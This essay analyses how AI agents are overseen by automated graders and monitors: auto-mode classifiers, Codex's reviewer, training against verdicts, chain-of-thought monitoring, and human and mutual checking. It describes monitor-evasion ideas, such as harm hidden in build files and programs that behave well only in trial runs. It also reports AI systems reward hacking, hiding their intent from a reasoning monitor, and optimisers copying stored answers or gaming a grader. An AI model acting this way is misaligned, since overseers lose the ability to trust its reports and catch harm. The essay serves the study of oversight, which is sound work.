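Here s is the share of the first stage's misses that the second stage would also miss. If the second stage caught all of them, s would be 0, and the second stage would miss 10.4% of overeager actions on its own. If it missed all of them, s would be 1, and it would miss 17% on its own, so letting it read every action would catch nothing extra. The operator can estimate s by running the second stage on known bad actions that the first stage passed.

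The two stages use the same model but can make different errors. The second stage clears 95% of the first stage's false alarms, so step-by-step reasoning changes many verdicts. But reasoning cannot supply facts that are missing from the input, and both stages receive the same input apart from the final instruction.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness by hiding harm in the programs that a command runs. In one case, the user asked the agent to update a database by running "make migrate". The command matched the request, and auto mode allowed it. But the project's build file also contained an instruction to delete three tables, which a closer reading of the command would not have revealed.

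Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models, GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the results do not measure Anthropic's models. Of 102 tasks with hidden harm, 62.7% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no checks. The researchers then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the grader what changed. With the same agent and grader models, the harmful share fell to 6.9%.

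They also compared ways of informing a grader, and measured false alarms with a harmless twin of each task. The twin had the same request and command, but the program it ran did nothing wrong.

| What the grader received | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
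| The full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Adding more text made the grader rate good and bad commands alike as more suspicious, while the effects observed in the trial run helped it tell them apart. The researchers tested a system they had built themselves, on tasks that hide the harm on purpose. Neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to the method, for example with a program that behaves well in the trial run and does its damage later.

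Codex's reviewer reads tool output and can open files, so it could discover what a build file does, but only if it received the request. Wu and colleagues did not compare Codex on these tasks because most of the harms stay inside its default sandbox, where the reviewer would never see them.

When both stages lack the same fact, they can make the same error, and an operator who searches the logs only for disagreements will miss it. Finding the error requires comparing the verdicts with outside evidence, such as the files that actually changed or a planted case with a known answer. Anthropic's response to Apollo's attacks fits this diagnosis, since it mainly gave the classifier facts it had lacked and did not add a third stage.

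### Too much for the reviewer

Both systems return most denials to the agent, which spares the user a stream of false alarms. This protection weakens when false alarms cluster. If errors are independent, a false-denial rate of 0.4% would almost never produce three false denials in a row. But on the riskier targets in Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode blocked 34.8% of safe actions, and at that rate any three consecutive safe actions have about a 4% chance of all being denied. Three denials in a row would return the session to the manual approval that auto mode was meant to replace, just when the work is most dangerous.

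In Codex, the number of reviews depends on how restrictive the sandbox is. If it is too restrictive, the reviewer mostly handles routine requests, so OpenAI recommends loosening it slightly for common safe tasks. To detect this problem, OpenAI tracks how often the agent requests to act outside the sandbox, how long reviews take and how often users override them.

A long session can also contain more than the reviewer reads. According to *SWE-BENIGN*, Codex's reviewer cuts its input to two allowances of 10,000 tokens and 40 recent entries. The median prompt in that collection has about 121,000 tokens at full length. A fact from early in the session may therefore be missing when the reviewer decides whether the user gave permission. The operator could detect this failure by reviewing the same requests again with the full history and counting how many verdicts change.

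An outage is the easiest failure to notice, because work stops. Both systems appear to block actions when the grader returns no verdict, which is the safer response for a single action. But the users who turned auto mode off in September had to approve commands by hand or run them without any check.

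## What happens when the overseen system is trained on the verdicts

Auto mode and Auto-review check agents that don't change between verdicts. When a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, the overseen system changes in response and can learn the grader's mistakes.

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts, and a model makes 100 attempts at a task it cannot do. If the grader's errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad attempt passes is:

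1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

With a miss rate of 0.1%, reaching the same chance would take 1,000 bad attempts, and a large training run can include far more.

A single wrong pass can have a large effect. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the training procedure compares each attempt's score with the average for the task. If the grader wrongly passes one of 100 attempts and fails the rest, the average is 0.01. The pass is 0.99 above the average and each failure is 0.01 below it, so the update reinforces the wrongly passed attempt far more strongly than it discourages any one failure.

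If the grader passed a bad attempt by chance, it will mostly reject similar attempts later, and training will undo the change in the model. The effect of a consistent mistake accumulates. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are good and the grader passes them all. It also passes the 1% of bad attempts that share a certain feature, and rejects the rest. Each round of training doubles the odds that an attempt passes.

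| Rounds of training | Good attempts | Bad attempts that pass | Bad attempts that fail | Grader's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.95% | 94.05% | 1% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 10.7% | 33.1% | 24% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 15.7% | 1.5% | 91% |

The grader has not changed, but its miss rate has risen from 1% to 91%, because nearly all the remaining bad attempts are the kind it passes. A grader's miss rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of its miss rate afterwards.

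The training in this example still did a lot of good, but the outcome is worse on harder tasks. If only 0.1% of the first attempts were good, wrongly passed attempts would outnumber them ten to one and receive most of the reward. The doubling rate is invented, but a consistent grading mistake will spread at any rate of learning unless another part of the reward counteracts it.

### Which verdicts should enter the reward

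Grading every attempt gives the training procedure frequent feedback, so it can correct ordinary faults quickly. But each attempt is also another chance for the system to find something the grader wrongly passes.

A developer could instead penalise only the attempts that a trigger selects and the grader then flags. As with random audits, training encourages cheating when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. Suppose cheating earns 1 point more than honest work, and the penalty is 10 points. If the trigger selects 90% of the cheating attempts and the grader flags 90% of those, cheating loses 7.1 points on average, so training discourages it. But a form of cheating that sets off the trigger only 5% of the time gains 0.55 points on average, so training encourages it. The system can improve its reward either by no longer cheating or by cheating in ways that don't set off the trigger,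 and the developer sees fewer flags in both cases.

Grading every attempt, or a random sample of them, prevents the system from learning to avoid being selected for grading. A 20-point penalty on a random 5% of bad attempts has the same average effect as a 1-point penalty on all of them, but the signal is much noisier, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points per bad attempt. The system also still gains from anything the grader misjudges.

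The remaining option is to keep the verdict out of the reward. Training then does not directly favour outputs that fool the check, so the check's verdicts stay informative. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring, which covers reinforcement learning, adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it monitors.

A check of this kind corrects nothing until someone acts on it, for example by repairing a task that rewards cheating. If the developer instead discards each flagged training run and starts again without fixing the cause, a bad run can eventually pass. When every run is bad and the check misses 10% of bad runs, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes within ten tries. This is the same selection effect as before, but it occurs over a handful of runs rather than a huge number of attempts. Fixing the cause avoids it.

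### Training against a monitor that reads the reasoning

Developers have a particular reason to keep checks on the chain of thought out of the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model's reasoning may contain information that training rewards the model for leaving out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. If the reasoning also affects the reward, training may remove that information from the reasoning too.

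Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied a reasoning model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded passing tests. The model sometimes passed the tests without doing the work. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored it for this cheating. In their main comparison, GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it read both the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions.

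Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict on the reasoning to the reward. With a small amount of optimisation, this produced a more capable and better-behaved agent than training on the tests alone. With more optimisation, the agent still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, so the monitor stopped catching it. They concluded that developers may have to accept somewhat less capable or less well-behaved models to keep the reasoning informative, because it is hard to tell when the reasoning has stopped being informative.

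The experiment covers one kind of task and one family of models. OpenAI's later paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds that, on average, reinforcement learning at current frontier scale does not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. On some tasks that needed little reasoning, however, the chains of thought grew shorter during training and monitoring became less effective. These results concern OpenAI's frontier training in general, not training with a reward designed to penalise incriminating thoughts.

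An accident at OpenAI resembled Baker and colleagues' experiment more closely. In some reinforcement learning for recent models, graders that contributed to the reward could see the models' reasoning. OpenAI investigated and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. A grader that can see the reasoning may base little of its score on it, so the accident may have put much less pressure on the reasoning than a direct penalty would.

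Models also seem to have little ability to change how they reason on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which models were instructed how to reason, such as by avoiding a certain word. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models, and most models scored below 10%. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards cut the success rate more than tenfold.

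This is some reassurance against a model that tries to disguise its reasoning. It is less reassuring about training on the monitor's verdicts, where nobody asks the model to hide anything. Training rewards some chains of thought more than others, so their content can shift gradually even if the model can't change it at will.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making this separation standard practice. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls the safety-case standard an aspiration and describes the guidelines as a first version.

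According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Under other guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and run a live, high-recall monitor that can alert staff and pause the run.

The graders therefore shape what the model does, while the monitor can read its reasoning and report to people. In Baker and colleagues' comparison, hiding the reasoning raised the miss rate from 5% to 40%. At those rates, graders that can't see the reasoning would miss eight times as much cheating, and the developer would rely on the monitor and on better tasks to deal with what they miss.

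Even when graders can't see the reasoning, a penalty on actions can still change it, because the same network produces both. Staff could also bring the monitor's verdicts back into training by using them to select examples. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, which could reveal changes in the reasoning.

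A grader can also spread its faults to other models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, says developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including as a grader or a source of training data. They could then try to remove its influence.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would be a real safety case for sufficiently advanced models. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Blocked attempts matter for training because they can show what the reward is encouraging before any harm occurs.

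Outside researchers are due to examine part of this question. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo Research assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

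### Graders in self-improving agents

A grader can come under the same pressure when nobody is updating a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems that improve an AI agent by rewriting its instructions. One model proposes a change, and a program tests the agent on a set of cases, mostly contract and compliance reviews. The program keeps the change if the score does not fall. Many of the scores depend on a model grader. The work involved only about fifty rounds across ten sets of cases, but it still exposed serious faults in the scoring:

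- The optimiser found wording that the grader favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no better at finding defects.
- A data error had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. The optimiser deleted correct rules about tax clauses, because following them lowered the score.
- In early runs without proper isolation, agents found stored copies of the expected answers and passed all 47 contract cases. Without that access, the agent passed 32.
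- While trying to improve a grader of code quality, the optimiser replaced its rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could not read the result and recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. That was closer to the reference ratings on average than the original grader's scores, so the program kept the broken version.

Only the first failure came from the grader's judgement. The others came from the labels, the test environment and the scoring program, so using a stronger grader would not have prevented them.

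Improving the grader was also hard. Four revisions of the code-quality rubric did not increase exact agreement with the reference ratings. Asking the grader to give its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi treats this as evidence that constraining a grader works better than advising it. But there were only 54 code repositories, so matches rose from 23 to 28, and the grader had matched 25 with the original rubric. Each figure comes from one run, and a model calibrated on human ratings supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the repositories.

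Wahi's remedy is to make the grader an adviser and give mechanical checks the final say. Each proposed change goes through three steps:

1. A program rejects changes that make too many edits, break the output format or tell the agent to use tools it shouldn't. No model can overrule a rejection.
2. A reviewing model judges whether the change teaches a general rule or memorises particular cases.
3. The program applies the change, tests the agent again and restores the old instructions if the pass rate on the training cases falls.

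The program also holds out some cases from the start. The models that propose and review changes never see them, and the program takes only the overall pass rate from them. If the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones, the agent has probably learned the particular cases rather than the task.

Another safeguard is to plant a case whose official answer no honest analysis could produce, and to audit any agent that gets a perfect score. Wahi discovered this by accident, when a faulty case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The agents that had found the stored answers passed it.

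These checks take little compute. In one run with 100 cases, proposing and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens, while testing the agent took about 45 million.

The evidence that they work is thinner. Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, which supports testing the result instead of trusting the review. But the 13 include the broken rubric, which, according to Wahi, the program accepted and a person caught. The best evidence of general improvement is a run in which the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones.

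Held-out cases can reveal memorised answers, but if the same grader scores them, wording that inflates the grader's scores will inflate them there too. The rule that restores old instructions has the same weakness because it relies on the pass rate. Catching the rise from 23.1% to 80.0% would require a measure independent of that grader, such as the agent's precision in finding defects.

### When a system contains its own grader

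Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes a related problem in search engines and in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Developers use model graders to score these systems, but they also build the graders into them, for example to rank documents or select training data. If the same grader, or a similar one, later scores the system, the score partly measures how well the system has followed the grader's preferences.

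Dietz illustrates this with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. If an evaluator defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20, BM25 would get a perfect score even if its results were poor.

The effect can be large even when nobody trains the system. Suppose the system writes 100 answers to a question, has its grader check them, and returns one that passes. If every answer is bad and the grader wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, at least one will pass 63% of the time. If the same grader then evaluates the returned answers and repeats its verdicts, it will pass the system on 63% of such questions. A separate grader with the same error rate but independent errors would pass it on about 1%.

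Building the grader into the system can still improve the answers, and Dietz cites several studies in which people judged that it had. But it also removes the basis for trusting the grader as an evaluator. Researchers usually validate a grader by comparing its verdicts with human judgements on existing systems. If the two agree, developers build the grader into new systems, whose outputs differ from those used in the validation. Scores may then rise without a matching improvement in the answers, and a worse system can score higher than a better one.

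Dietz doubts that several graders, hidden labels or varied prompts will solve this for long, because developers can build those into their systems too. Dietz proposes comparing the grader's verdicts with new human judgements of current systems in every evaluation cycle. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* is a short position paper that relies on earlier experiments, so it does not establish how quickly a grader's validation becomes outdated.

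People can also supply part of the test. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends that experts list the specific information a good answer must contain, and that a model only check whether each piece is present. This gives the grader a narrower job and brings in information from outside the system. It works less well if a model can guess the list from the question, since the overseen system could then write answers to fit the list.

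Dietz argues that developers can build a model grader into a system as a reusable part, but not human judgement. That is true when a person must judge a new output. But developers also train models on past human ratings, and a model can learn the raters' consistent mistakes as readily as a grader's. New ratings from people who make the same mistakes would not expose them.

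## Ending the chain of evaluators at people, known answers or fixed tests

An operator who doubts a grader can add a second grader to check it, and then has the same doubt about the second. The problem rests on three premises:

1. An operator may rely on a verdict only after checking the grader that gave it.
2. Checking a grader means relying on another checker's verdicts.
3. No grader may check itself, either directly or through a loop of other graders.

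In any finite chain of graders, nothing checks the last one, so the operator cannot justify relying on its verdicts. The grader below it then counts as unchecked too, and so on down to the first. Adding another grader doesn't help, because nothing checks the new one either. Philosophers call this problem a regress.

The most common answer to the question of who checks the grader is that some checks, called anchors, don't need another grader's approval. An engineer who plants a command that deletes a database already knows the command is bad. A ten-line program that compares two files gives the same result every time, and anyone can read its code. A user's considered answer largely settles what that user wants, because that answer is what the grader is meant to predict.

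An anchor can also be useful without being perfect. Suppose it is wrong on at most a share e of cases. The grader's accuracy and its agreement with the anchor can differ only on those cases, so:

agreement − e ≤ accuracy ≤ agreement + e

If a grader agrees with the anchor 90% of the time and the anchor is wrong on at most 3% of cases, the grader's accuracy is between 87% and 93%. The operator may not know the anchor's error rate exactly, but if the limit is really 4%, the range widens by only one point on each side. The operator needs only a rough limit on the anchor's errors, which is easier to get than proof that every verdict is right.

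### Mechanical tests and proofs

A mechanical test settles only the question written into its code. A software test shows whether a program gave the expected result on particular inputs. A proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof, can show that a program meets its specification on all inputs. Neither shows that people chose the right thing to check. A sorting program could provably return its output in order and still lose half the items if its specification didn't require it to keep them all.

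A fixed test can also reject good work. In one of Wahi's contract suites, an agent had to quote the text that broke a rule. The scoring program divided the number of words shared by the agent's and a reviewer's quotations by the number that appeared in either, and required a score of at least 0.5. If the reviewer marked 40 words and the agent quoted only the 15 that mattered, the agent scored 0.375 and failed. In another case, the agent returned correct findings as a list, and the scoring program crashed because it expected a different format.

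These are bad tests, but an engineer can find the fault by reading the rule, and the repair applies to every later case. A model grader's mistakes are harder to locate. One grader in Wahi's study gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The grader had identified the error handling but praised it as defensive.

Wahi lists eleven kinds of evaluation failure and finds no mechanical remedy for three of them. In one, the grader treats a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term. In another, it rejects a correct explanation because the wording differs from the reference. Wahi also acknowledges that the reviewing model in his own system can fail like any other grader. A program can establish which files a coding agent's command changed, but not whether the user would have agreed to the command. Most of auto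 mode's misses came from misjudging whether the user had consented.

### Known answers

To carry out a meta-evaluation, an operator collects outputs whose correct verdicts are known, runs the grader on them and counts its mistakes. If the grader's accuracy is p and the operator wants to know it to within E at 95% confidence, the number of labelled outputs needed is about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

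If a grader is right 90% of the time, 384 labels are enough to estimate its accuracy to within 3 points. Getting within 1 point takes nine times as many, about 3,460. The number of labels needed is the same whether the grader checks a million outputs or a billion.

The formula also applies to the miss rate, but then every labelled case has to be a bad output. Random samples contain few of those, so the operator has to plant or write most of the cases.

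Comparing two graders can take more labels than measuring one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 400 labelled cases to test ways of reducing bias in five model graders. Five combinations of model and method produced improvements of 4.5 to 11.5 percentage points, clearly more than chance would explain. Two of the models showed only smaller gains, which could not be distinguished from chance with 400 cases.

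Labels can also correct a grader's results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a grader's raw scores flatter weak systems and understate strong ones. Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A system that is right 60% of the time gets a pass rate of 65%, and one that is right 95% of the time gets 91%. If the operator has measured the two error rates on labelled cases, the true share of right answers is:

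(pass rate − share of wrong answers passed) / (share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

For the weaker system, this gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 60%. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the grader's output as correct or use rougher fixes, such as asking the grader several times.

The correction depends on the measured error rates, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that these may not carry over from one overseen system to another. Suppose a new system's wrong answers are subtler, and the grader passes 40% of them instead of 20%. If the new system is also right 60% of the time, the old correction would estimate its accuracy at 71%, so the operator needs fresh labels for the new system.

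Labels can also be wrong, even when the human reviewers were right. The data error that led Wahi's optimiser to delete correct tax rules came from a program that imported reviewers' decisions. When the program couldn't find a certain piece of text in a record, it marked the contract as compliant, even if the reviewer had written that the contract broke the rules.

A small labelled set can also mislead if developers use it to improve the grader. Wahi's team tuned a code-quality grader until it matched people's scores on 80% of 15 repositories, but it matched the labels on only 52% of all 54. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since a model labelled the other 39 repositories. But even without tuning, a score of 80% on 15 cases would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

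### How far a grader can stretch the labels

Because human labels are expensive, an operator might have a model grade thousands of outputs and use a few human labels to correct the result. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how many labels this can save.

In their setting, each output is either right or wrong, and the operator wants to know how often the system is right. A few outputs have true labels, and many more have only the grader's verdict. A standard method takes the grader's average score on the large sample and corrects it with the labelled one:

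estimated score = average verdict on the large sample + average of (true label − verdict) on the labelled sample

A refined version gives the verdicts less weight when they are unreliable. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method in this setting gives a more precise estimate. Even with unlimited verdicts, n labels give an estimate no more precise than n / (1 − ρ²) labels would give alone, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels.

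If the grader matches the true labels no more often than the system answers correctly, ρ² is at most one half, so using the grader can at most halve the number of true labels needed. An operator who would need 1,000 labels without a grader still needs at least 500 with one.

The saving in labels is often smaller. Suppose a system gives 900 right answers out of 1,000, and the grader flags 45 of the right answers and 45 of the 100 wrong ones. The grader agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but half of its flags are wrong. The operator would still need about 820 labels instead of 1,000.

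High agreement can even be useless. This system gets 90% of its answers right, so a program that passed a random 90% of them would agree with the labels 82% of the time and report the correct average score. It would save no labels, because the operator would need as many to check that score as to measure the system directly.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on two sets of questions with known answers and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions for chatbots. The possible saving stayed below a factor of two in nearly every case. The exceptions came when strong models graded much weaker ones, or when the grader gave probabilities rather than yes-or-no verdicts and was somewhat stronger than the system it graded.

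The limit assumes that the operator draws the labelled cases at random and that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is much easier, the grader can save more labelling. In an extension of the result, the limit rises from two to ten for a grader that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the system. Judging may be much easier in many oversight tasks. For example, it is easier to see that a command deletes a database than to write the program that needed the database. The theorem concerns only a system's average score, so a weak grader could still be useful for blocking individual actions.

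The same mathematics applies when a second model checks a grader's verdicts. If the second model is no more accurate than the grader, it can at most halve the number of human labels needed to evaluate the grader. Some human labels are still needed whenever a model checks the grader.

A weak grader can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose it is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. System A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and system B on the same 80 and 15 more. If the grader treats its own answers as correct, it marks A wrong on 5 questions and B wrong on 15. B is the better system but gets the lower score because it avoids more of the grader's mistakes.

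### Telling similar systems apart

Even a grader that ranks systems well overall can fail on the comparisons developers care about most. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) compared several automatic evaluations with Chatbot Arena's user-voted rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They then repeated the calculation using only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by no more than about the improvement that research papers typically report.

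| Evaluation | All pairs | Close pairs | Margin for a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length | 0.87 | 0.20 | 2 points |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 | 2 points |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 | 2 points |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.5 points |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.87 means that the automatic evaluation and the human votes put about 93% of pairs in the same order. At 0.20, they agree on about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who sees a gain of one or two points on AlpacaEval therefore has little reason to think people would prefer the new model.

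Several of these evaluations compare every system with one fixed reference model. WildBench uses three and combines the results. On close pairs, this gave a τ of 0.46, while no single reference gave a τ above 0. However, using three references triples the number of comparisons, and when Xu and colleagues divided AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons among several references, they found no consistent improvement.

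Some of the disagreement may come from the human votes. When two systems are nearly equal, a limited number of voters can also rank them in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned Chatbot Arena's reliability. A low τ on close pairs shows that the grader and the human votes disagree, but not how much of the error comes from each.

### People

People usually have the final say on questions that no program can settle, but they have a poor record as reviewers of routine commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In a test environment, they approved or rejected an AI agent's requests. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

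Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers rejected 143 (13.6%) and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The study has several weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would not have hurt them, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Anthropic sells the product that did better. The company gives no false-alarm rates for the study, and a reviewer can catch more dangerous commands by rejecting more commands overall. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a gap of 75 points.

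By the published counts, the testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, so some of the same commands seem to have been difficult for both people and the classifier.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans are fewer and easier to read than shell commands, although users may also reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

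Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

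This comparison's evidence that a model reviews better than people depends on another model's scores, which also need checking, and Anthropic reports no human check of them. Errors that affected both groups equally would be unlikely to create the difference, but the scoring model could create it by rating manual sessions more harshly. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Since the figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how often serious harm occurs in either mode.

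People do better when comparing two answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 reviewers, mostly graduate students, judged answers to the MT-Bench questions. Excluding votes for a tie, two reviewers agreed 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with reviewers 85% of the time. With ties included, two reviewers agreed 63% of the time.

Two reviewers who were each right 89% of the time would agree about 81% of the time if every comparison had a right answer and their mistakes were independent. But some comparisons are matters of taste, and unclear instructions cause some disagreement. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions of the same criteria. They also warn that a grader's correlation with human scores can look artificially high when the people are uncertain.

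### Using people rarely and on chosen cases

A person who anchors the chain of evaluators has to judge a few hundred cases well, which is a different job from approving every command. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5% as a session went on, which is a good reason to ask people less often. But even early in a session they missed about 83%, so the task has to change too.

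Using the testers in the same way to audit the classifier would badly underestimate its misses. The testers found 6 of them. An operator who knew that they caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall might divide 6 by 0.136 and estimate 44 misses, but there were actually 116. Anthropic could count them only because it had planted the commands. Known answers are much better for measuring misses than a person watching a stream of requests.

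People are more useful for deciding what the known answers should be. They can take time over each case, see the evidence and answer a specific question. In the dispute over the semicolon and the three-year contract term, a human expert reviewed the grader's verdict and was certain it was wrong. On the code-quality project, senior engineers settled disagreements by discussion before recording a score.

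Several reviewers can make up for individual mistakes if each is fairly accurate. If three people are each right 89% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 97% of the time. At five minutes a case, having three people label 384 cases would take 96 hours, which is practical for an occasional test of a grader but not for every output. Combining votes would help the testers in Anthropic's study much less. Even if a single rejection out of three blocked a command, they would catch about 35% of the dangerous ones.

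Reviewers should record their answers before they see the grader's. In the MT-Bench study, when a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, but a reviewer who defers to the grader no longer provides an independent check on it.

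Expert judgement is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026) had experts evaluate models on business decisions and concludes that human evaluation is the best method for open-ended tasks. It also says that a different group of experts would produce different numbers, and that testing newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. An operator can keep the old cases and labels, but they become less useful as the overseen system makes different mistakes.

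Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Such changes are rare enough for a person to examine carefully, and a mistake can do enough damage to justify the time. Anthropic's study doesn't show how well people would review these changes, because it tested them on single commands in the middle of other work.

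## Ending the chain of evaluators by having them check one another

The second answer to the regress is to have graders check one another in a loop, with no grader at the top. If A checks B, B checks C and C checks A, every grader has a checker. This requires dropping the premise that no grader may check itself indirectly, through other graders.

Economists first studied this problem among people. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), starts with the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. Hurwicz answers that enforcement often works anyway. Some penalties need no guard. For example, a device can slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials are also honest by conviction and have the power to discipline others. Automatic penalties and honest officials both resemble the anchors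 described earlier.

His other examples rely on mutual checking. Police watch citizens, elected supervisors watch the police, and citizens can vote the supervisors out. In his smallest example, guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3.

Hurwicz says this circle works only if watching a guard makes that guard behave. If all three take bribes, each has a reason to overlook the others. He notes that even a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying the rules when everyone else breaks them. Likewise, a circle of three graders that all pass the same kind of bad output is as stable as a circle of three accurate ones.

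### Secretly arranged misbehaviour

Hurwicz also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, which also advanced their careers. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) develops a similar idea into a contract that keeps a monitor honest even when observing takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor observes.

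Rahman's (2010) working paper opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he can skip the count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without looking. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same flaw.

Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

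Rahman works out the payments for a monitor, Robinson, who watches a worker, Friday. The owner secretly tells Friday to shirk on a share s of days and to work on the rest. Taking the effort of one check as the unit, Robinson receives 1/s for correctly reporting a day of shirking and 1/(1 − s) for correctly reporting a day of work. If he misses a share m of the shirking and wrongly reports it on a share f of the working days, his average pay is:

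s × (1 − m)/s + (1 − s) × (1 − f)/(1 − s) = 2 − m − f

Perfect checking earns Robinson 2 and takes effort worth 1. Giving the same report every day earns him 1 and takes no effort. Both leave him with 1, so he is just willing to check. If the owner doubles the payments, checking leaves him with 3 and giving the same report leaves him with 2. At the original rates, his average pay is twice his balanced accuracy, the measure Kumar and colleagues used to score graders, and he cannot raise it by always giving the more common verdict.

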